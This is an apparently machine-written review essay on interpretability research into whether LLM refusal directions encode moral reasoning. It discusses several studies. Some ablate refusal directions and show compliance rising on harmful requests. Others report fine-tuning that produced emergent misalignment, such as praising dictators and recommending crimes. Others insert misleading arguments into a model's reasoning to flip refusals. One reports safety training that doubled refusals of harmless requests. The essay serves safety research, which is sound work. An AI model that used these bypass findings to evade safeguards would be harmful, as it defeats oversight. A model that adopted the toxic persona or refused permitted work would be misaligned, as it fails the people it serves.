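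This reply is correct about redundancy, which may be the sense of depth that matters more for safety. A model that understands harm perfectly but stops acting on that understanding after one signal fails is dangerous. But the reply shows only that refusal lacks a backup, and the refusal could still have been based on reasons. A developer would fix a missing backup by adding routes to refusal, as *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* attempts, but would fix a lack of reasons by changing what the model takes into account.

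Ablating the direction at every layer and token can disable many separate detectors at once if they share an output, so its success may not mean that refusal depends on a single route. Every system also has some point at which a single cut would stop all its behavior. Blocking a chat model's final layer, for example, would stop it from both refusing and answering. The refusal direction is unusual because ablating it stops refusal while leaving so much else working. Low redundancy is therefore a more serious criticism when entanglement is also low.

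To find out whether the legal program was applying the law, an investigator would change a clause that matters legally and see whether the answer changed, then reword a clause without affecting its meaning and see whether the answer stayed the same. This tests whether the program responds to reasons, which deleting its output would not do, and it works however many outputs the program has.

### Broad traits with compact controls

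Arditi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found directions for truth, sentiment and humor, so refusal may not be the only complex process with a simple control. Truth is the closest parallel to the legal check. A model needs knowledge about France to represent "Paris is the capital of France" as true, and it needs quite different knowledge for another statement. A single direction that separates true statements from false ones can at most summarize the result, so its existence doesn't show that the model's factual knowledge fits into one number.

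Emergent misalignment is a more surprising example because it involves a model's character rather than a single judgment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when a model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code.

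*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified the sparse autoencoder latent that was most effective for steering a model towards emergent misalignment. In the pretraining data, this latent responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it a "toxic persona" latent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior.

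These models' misalignment was easy to switch off, yet their bad behavior extended to many subjects that their training had never touched. This is a problem for the argument that a trait is only a surface trigger if it is easy to remove.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, went further and found the control before any bad training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B identical replies under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. The differences from four unrelated topics overlapped heavily, giving a small set of shared directions.

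Adding these directions to the ordinary model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut the share of misaligned answers afterwards from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior that the training was meant to teach, so removing the directions may have blocked that learning altogether, not just its spread to other subjects.

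Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the model's weights to remove the trait after training, and none worked. After the most precise edit, the trait came back in almost the same form. For refusal, by contrast, Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as ablation. A compact control can therefore be easy or hard to remove, so compactness and ease of removal need separate tests.

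Moral judgment may be harder to disrupt than refusal. *Value Entanglement* (2026) looked for a direction that controls how models rate the morality of actions. Setting the component along this direction to zero did not reliably disrupt the ratings, so the paper reversed the component's sign instead. The failure could mean that moral ratings depend on more than one direction, or only that the direction was poorly estimated.

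These comparisons make it more likely that a model with principled refusals would still have a compact control for them, which weakens the argument that easy removal shows a lack of depth. But they don't show that refusal is principled. A model can play a villain consistently across many subjects by following a stereotype, so even a very broad trait doesn't have to involve reasons. The examples are also a biased sample, because researchers who look for a compact control and don't find one are less likely to report the result.

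### Erasing a signal and persuading a model

A model that stops refusing after one edit is not necessarily easy to talk out of refusing, though the argument from removal sometimes raises that worry. Ablation and persuasion need very different kinds of access. Ablation changes the activations directly, so only someone who can run the model on their own machines can use it. Other experiments supply part of the model's reply or reasoning, which some services allow. An ordinary user can only send messages, which the model processes before they can affect the refusal signal.

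Ablation shows how a model would behave without the refusal signal, but it doesn't test whether any message can remove that signal. A model might be easy to ablate and still be very hard to manipulate with text, if no text that a person could find lowered the signal enough. Ablation alone is therefore a poor measure of resistance to manipulation, though it identifies a weak point that someone might exploit through text.

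There is some evidence that prompts alone can suppress a model's activation along the refusal direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reran successful prompts from four kinds of attack while holding that activation at its average value for undisguised harmful requests. Nearly all the attacks then failed, and the paper concludes that they had worked by suppressing the refusal signal.

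That experiment alone can't establish the conclusion. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it would probably block even an attack that hadn't suppressed it. Measuring how attacks change the refusal signal is a more direct test. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix lowered it in one model, and other studies found that some disguises lower it while others leave it high. Suppressing this signal is therefore only one of the ways to manipulate a model.

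*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a model with both weaknesses. This defended version of Gemma 2 9B complied with 82.0% of harmful requests under a text attack, the same rate as the undefended model. It was also more sensitive to ablation than the other models defended in the same way. The paper suggests that the model still relied on one dominant route to refusal, which the attack suppressed. This is only one model, but the result is consistent with the idea that low redundancy can also make a model easier to manipulate.

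Resistance to manipulation can conflict with responsiveness to reasons. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* inserted arguments into GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning. An argument that a harmful request was legitimate turned 6 of 10 refusals into answers (5 of 10 when repeated), and an argument that a harmless request was dangerous produced refusals in all 7 cases. This is a bad security result, but a model that weighs reasons should change its answer when the relevant facts change, for instance if it learns that the person asking how to get into a locked account owns it. GPT-OSS failed because it accepted a false account of the facts. To resist manipulation without ignoring reasons, a model has to judge whether a claim is believable, and ablating the refusal direction doesn't test that.

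Training against manipulation can also make a model refuse more in general. Ma and colleagues trained Llama with the reward that checked only its decision, which raised its average rate of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn conversations from 59.9% to 90.4%. The same training raised its refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 10.0% to 20.4%, and on a second test of over-refusal from 30.0% to 54.4%. Part of the added resistance may therefore come from a lower threshold for refusing rather than a better understanding of what the attackers wanted.

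## Whether the refusal direction summarises moral principles

The test suggested for the legal program also works for a model. Researchers can change what makes a request right or wrong and check whether the refusal signal changes too.

### Two hypotheses and what they predict

According to the compression hypothesis, a model represents many morally relevant considerations before it replies, such as how serious a harm is, how likely it is, who has agreed to it and what the user wants to achieve. The refusal direction carries only their combined verdict. If c₁, …, cₙ are the considerations and s is the activation's component along the refusal direction, then

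s = g(v), where v = f(c₁, …, cₙ)

The function f weighs the considerations into a verdict v, and g turns a bad verdict into a large component. The rival hypothesis is simpler:

s = g(h)

Here h is a narrow cue for harm, such as how closely a request resembles the dangerous requests in the safety data. The model may still represent the other considerations, but they don't affect whether it refuses.

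Both hypotheses put a single number in control of refusal, but they differ about what should change it.

| Test | If the direction carries a moral verdict | If refusal responds to a narrow cue of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cases | The signal follows whatever makes the new case wrong | The signal follows resemblance to familiar harmful requests |
| Mitigating context | The signal falls when context makes the act acceptable | The signal stays high while the cue is present |
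| Wrongs without danger | The signal rises | The signal stays low |
| Moral judgment after ablation | Intact or impaired | Intact |

A parent whose child is locked in a hot car may ask how to break into it. The request resembles a thief's, but the context makes it acceptable. A professor who wants an excuse to fail a disliked student is planning something wrong that puts nobody in danger. A model might help the professor anyway if its developers want it to leave such choices to users, so the refusal signal is a better test than the reply.

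The last row of the table is the least useful. Because v comes before s, v can survive ablation under either hypothesis, so the result would favor compression only if ablation impaired the model's judgment.

### What refusal responds to in four models

Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (September 2026) is the most direct test so far. It covers Olmo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B.

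Reblitz-Richardson studied how the models represent morality by comparing their activations on morally loaded and neutral text from three datasets of stories, fables and everyday statements. One pair contrasts a woman who returns extra change with one who only counts hers. Each dataset gave one direction, and the three directions span a three-dimensional "moral subspace". Reblitz-Richardson also computed a harm direction from matched harmful and harmless requests, and a judgment direction that separates activations preceding approval from those preceding disapproval. The judgment direction was computed at the same template token as the refusal direction.

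Olmo's moral subspace formed during pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757). Refusal changed much more, as the base model's closest equivalent of the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final one. The fair comparison is between 0.155 and 0.757, but the paper compares 0.155 with 0.999, which measures how stable the moral subspace was within pretraining. Olmo therefore seems to have had most of its moral knowledge before it learned to refuse in its current way.

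To test whether refusal uses that knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between matched requests with opposite outcomes. Copying everything shifted the refusal signal by some amount. The next step was to copy only the part of the activation that lay along the k directions on which moral and neutral texts differed most. The transfer is

R(k) = (shift from copying k moral directions) / (shift from copying everything)

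If the full copy moved the signal by 10 units and the moral part moved it by 3, R would be 0.3. The table shows the results for Olmo.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Transfer to moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Copying more than three moral directions had no further effect on refusal, while the effect on judgment kept growing. Copying the harm direction alone gave a refusal transfer of 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Olmo's refusals respond to harm but not to most of the moral content that its judgments use.

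Olmo also doesn't seem to refuse on the basis of a moral verdict. On requests that kept a similar form but escalated over five levels, from personal budgeting to money laundering, its refusal rate never exceeded 17% and didn't rise steadily. A model that relied on such a verdict should have refused the worst requests much more often.

The evidence that Olmo's refusals depend little on this moral content is stronger than the evidence that they depend on harm instead. The harm direction and the 16 moral directions together account for at most 0.33 + 0.24 = 0.57 of the effect on refusal, and less if they overlap. Reblitz-Richardson examined the ten attention heads that contribute most to the refusal signal and classified none as responding clearly to either harm or moral content. Something else also affects refusal, possibly the wording of the request or moral content in another form. The moral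 directions came from texts about what people did, and a model may represent the same considerations differently when a user asks for help.

The gap between refusal and judgment is also uncertain. In a related comparison on 42 pairs, the difference in transfer was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The paper estimates that resolving this difference would take about 140 pairs. The two rows of the table also use different sets of pairs, because the refusal test grew from 23 pairs to 42 while the judgment set stayed the same.

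### The exceptions

The other models don't repeat Olmo's pattern.

| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment | Harm direction alone, to refusal | The paper's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | Harm |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 | More than one harm cue, otherwise unresolved |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | Broad moral content |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Harm, from correlations only |

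Llama's refusals respond to moral content about as broadly as its judgments do, which the compression hypothesis predicts. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether harm alone could explain this. The harm direction covered 3.6% of the moral directions that drive Llama's refusals. Four harm directions covered 21%, less than the 24% covered by four directions that separate positive from negative sentiment.

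The contrast between Llama and Olmo is less sharp than the table suggests, because the Llama figures come from layer 12 and the Olmo figures from layer 16. At layer 12, Olmo's transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a gap of 0.10. The paper calls Qwen's larger gap of 0.12 unresolved. Still, Llama's refusal transfer was about twice Olmo's at the same layer.

In GPT-OSS, the refusal direction during reasoning had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the copying test on this model because no single direction cleanly removed its refusals. But Yamaguchi and colleagues found a direction, averaged over the chain of thought, that removed most refusals, so the test may be possible.

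The paper also treats the angle between the refusal and judgment directions as a sign that the two decisions are separate. The cosine between them was 0.10 in Olmo, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.08 in Llama. But Llama had the lowest cosine even though its refusal responds most broadly to moral content. Two decisions can have different directions and still depend on the same considerations, so the angle is a poor guide to what refusal is based on.

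At the last template token, activations in all four models vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Moral judgment and refusal both have to pass through these few dimensions, yet in Olmo moral judgment responds to much more moral content than refusal does. A compact output can therefore reflect broad moral input, and the small number of dimensions can't explain why refusal responds to less.

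### Different harms, similar refusals

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary by category of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is some evidence that the refusal direction summarises moral principles, since fraud and violence are wrong for different reasons but can both lead to refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that some harm features are shared between categories. It also raises the possibility of a chain from harm through legality and consequences to refusal, but leaves testing this to future work.

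The contrast between varied harms and uniform refusals is only partial. Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions were very similar across most content-policy refusals, but much less similar across all kinds of refusal. Different harms also share a large component. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) describes a subspace of harmful subconcepts with one dominant direction. Steering along that direction nearly eliminated harmfulness with little loss of usefulness.

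*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating one direction suppressed refusals that came from safety training, but even five dimensions couldn't reliably control refusal in general contexts. The single direction therefore doesn't summarize every reason a model might have for declining. It could still summarize the moral reasons, or it could be a trigger that the model learned from safety examples. This result doesn't distinguish between the two, because both would be specific to safety.

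A shared trigger explains the pattern Zhao and colleagues found just as well as a summary of moral principles does. Suppose a model has separate detectors for violence, fraud and privacy violations, and refuses whenever any one of them exceeds a set threshold. The detectors would have different directions, but every refusal would use the same output. Similar refusal directions therefore show that different kinds of harm lead to a shared output, but not whether the model weighs moral considerations at that point.

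Requests with mixed considerations could show whether the refusal direction acts as a summary or a trigger. Suppose a summary leads to refusal when the considerations add up to more than 1, and a trigger does so when any single score exceeds 1. A request that scores 0.6 for fraud and 0.6 for privacy totals 1.2, so the model would refuse only if the direction is a summary. If a request scores 1.2 for violence but has a mitigating purpose worth −0.5, the total is 0.7, and the model would answer under the summary account but refuse under the trigger account.

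The refusal direction summarises moral principles only if the model weighs the features of a request by their moral relevance. Showing that the model trades features off against each other isn't enough, because it could also be adding up superficial cues. Pan and colleagues found that a hypothetical setting counted against refusal in the Llama model they trained, although calling a plan hypothetical often doesn't make it safer.

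Models' stated reasons for refusing are also weak evidence that the direction summarises moral principles. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to a request for a one-sentence explanation of a machine learning algorithm, the model refused because this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". It gave the same reason for refusing to write an essay on lowering the voting age. The direction may represent a judgement that the request is wrong, which the model then generates a justification for, or it may start a refusal that the model completes with familiar phrases. In either case, the intervention produced the moral explanation, not anything in the request.

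### When an argument changes the answer

Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into GPT-OSS's reasoning, which turned some refusals into compliance and some compliance into refusals. More forceful arguments reversed more refusals. The refusal signal also fell, but activity along about one in five random directions shifted as much, so the evidence comes from the changed replies rather than the signal.

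The paper calls this a potentially more auditable kind of safety, because explicit reasoning can change the decision, but acknowledges that an adversary could exploit it. Whether it is also a mark of principle depends on which arguments work. All the arguments in this test were misleading. A principled model should respond to sound arguments and resist deceptive ones, so the quantity of interest is

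D = P(answer changes | sound argument) − P(answer changes | deceptive argument)

A model that yields to 90% of sound arguments and 85% of deceptive ones has a D of only 0.05. It is easy to persuade but barely distinguishes good reasons from bad ones. A model that never changes its answer has a D of 0, and one that yields to 80% of sound arguments and 10% of deceptive ones has a D of 0.70. The GPT-OSS results estimate only the rate of yielding to deceptive arguments, so they can't show which of these models GPT-OSS resembles.

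It also isn't clear that the model responded to the reasons in the arguments. The paper's illustrative examples end by stating what the model should do, so it may have just followed that conclusion. The text also appeared as the model's own reasoning, so the model had less reason to distrust it than if a user had made the same claim.

A principled model also has to decide how much evidence a claim needs, and it should demand more when a mistake would be worse. Suppose that a user's claim has probability p of being true. If it is true, helping does good worth B, and if it is false, helping does harm worth H. Helping is worthwhile on average only when

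pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H)

If the harm of complying with a false claim (H) equals the benefit of complying with a true one (B), the claim needs to be more likely true than false. If H is 99 times B, the claim's probability must exceed 99%. An unverified claim should therefore often be enough for a low-risk request and almost never for a very dangerous one. A model that complies just as readily in both cases is responding to persuasion without weighing the possible harm against the benefit.

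How easily arguments can reverse a refusal may also be unrelated to the range of moral content the refusal depends on. GPT-OSS's refusals seem to depend mainly on harm, but arguments can reverse them. Llama's depend on broader moral content, yet its decision seems to settle at an earlier layer than Olmo's. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the breadth of this content might predict how reversible a refusal is. Three clear cases can't establish this, because the models also differ in size, training and design, and Llama was not tested with the same arguments.

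### Moral judgment after ablation

Few studies measure a model's moral judgments before and after ablating the refusal direction. TruthfulQA scores fell slightly after ablation, but the benchmark tests whether answers are true, not whether the model is willing to deceive.

Reblitz-Richardson's study is the main exception. It tested three models on 48 forced-choice moral scenarios. The table shows the number of correct answers, calculated from the reported accuracies.

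| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after ablation | Correct moral judgments out of 48, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 42 → 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 36 → 29 |

The changes in Olmo and Qwen are too small to mean much. Llama's loss of seven correct answers is more convincing, because ablating random directions had almost no effect. With ablation at half strength, Llama already lost about four correct answers while still refusing 90% of harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that Llama's refusal direction carries moral content, which would support compression in that model.

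A poorly chosen direction could also explain the loss. Wang and colleagues found a direction in the same model whose ablation cut refusals from 99% to 2% and barely changed its MMLU score (68.5 to 68.0). Ablating their other candidate directions removed refusal less completely and damaged general ability. Removing Reblitz-Richardson's direction from the weights of a single layer left more than half of Llama's refusals in place, so that direction may resemble the weaker candidates. Comparison with random directions can't rule this out, because they don't share whatever else the chosen direction contains. A simple check would be to ablate Wang and colleagues' direction and test the model's moral judgment.

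A separate experiment on Olmo tested whether the judgment direction influences refusal. Removing it at one layer raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100, while removing each of five random directions changed none. The narrow account doesn't predict this link. But moral accuracy didn't fall (74.2% before, 75.8% after), so the model's moral judgment may not depend much on this direction. Removing the refusal direction by the same method also raised refusals, to 78, which makes the method's results hard to interpret.

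*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests whether harmful prompts can still be detected from a model's activations after the refusal direction is removed. It compares base models, chat models and chat models without their refusal direction in four small model families. Linear detectors separated harmful from harmless prompts almost equally well with and without the direction, with AUCs differing by at most 0.003.

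They worked nearly as well in the base models, so models can learn the surviving signal without safety training, and it is little evidence about any principles that such training might add. Wording may account for part of the signal. Before Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, a classifier could separate the two main datasets almost perfectly because harmful prompts ended with a full stop and harmless ones usually didn't.

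Recognizing a dangerous request is also a much narrower task than judging right and wrong. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tests something closer to moral judgment, but it steers models towards commonsense morality instead of ablating the refusal direction. Steering improved moral scores by up to 21.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and hardly at all in Qwen 2.5 7B. Moral judgment may be easier to shift along one direction in Llama, which is another reason not to generalize from what Llama lost after ablation.

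### The missing experiment

A proper test would give the same moral questions to a model before and after ablation, and repeat the procedure with random directions. For each question, the effect of interest is

(change after ablating refusal) − (average change after ablating a random direction)

Suitable questions already exist. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) asks models to rate how wrong an action is from 0 to 4. The vignettes in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) include acts that are wrong but not dangerous, along with ratings from human respondents. A professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike scores 3.7, slightly above a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats (3.6). *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines the role of context by presenting each scenario in a base version and three variants,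 and compares models with 132 people on 20 of the scenarios.

The test would need many more than 48 questions. At 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on a single score is about 12 percentage points for 48 questions and under 3 points for 1,000. The test would also have to count refusals separately. Most models in the context study refused or gave an invalid answer less than 5% of the time, but Llama 2 7B did much more often. Ablation could make such a model answer questions it used to decline, which would change its average score even if its judgments stayed the same.

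Ratings alone wouldn't test honesty or whether the model acts on its values. Researchers could also ask the model what it would do in a given situation, such as whether it would report a loss to a client, and then present it with that choice. They could then check whether ablating the refusal direction changes the stated value, the choice or both.

Because intact judgment fits both hypotheses, the experiment would also have to measure the refusal signal in the original model. Researchers could write requests in which danger and wrongness vary separately, have people rate each request on both, and fit

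s = a + b × danger + c × wrongness

If the direction represents a moral judgment, c should be clearly positive and b should be close to zero once the equation includes wrongness. If refusal responds to a narrow cue of harm, b should be clearly positive and c close to zero. The requests would have to involve wrongs that are rare in safety data, because otherwise a model could appear to track wrongness when it had only learned a separate trigger for each familiar kind of wrong.
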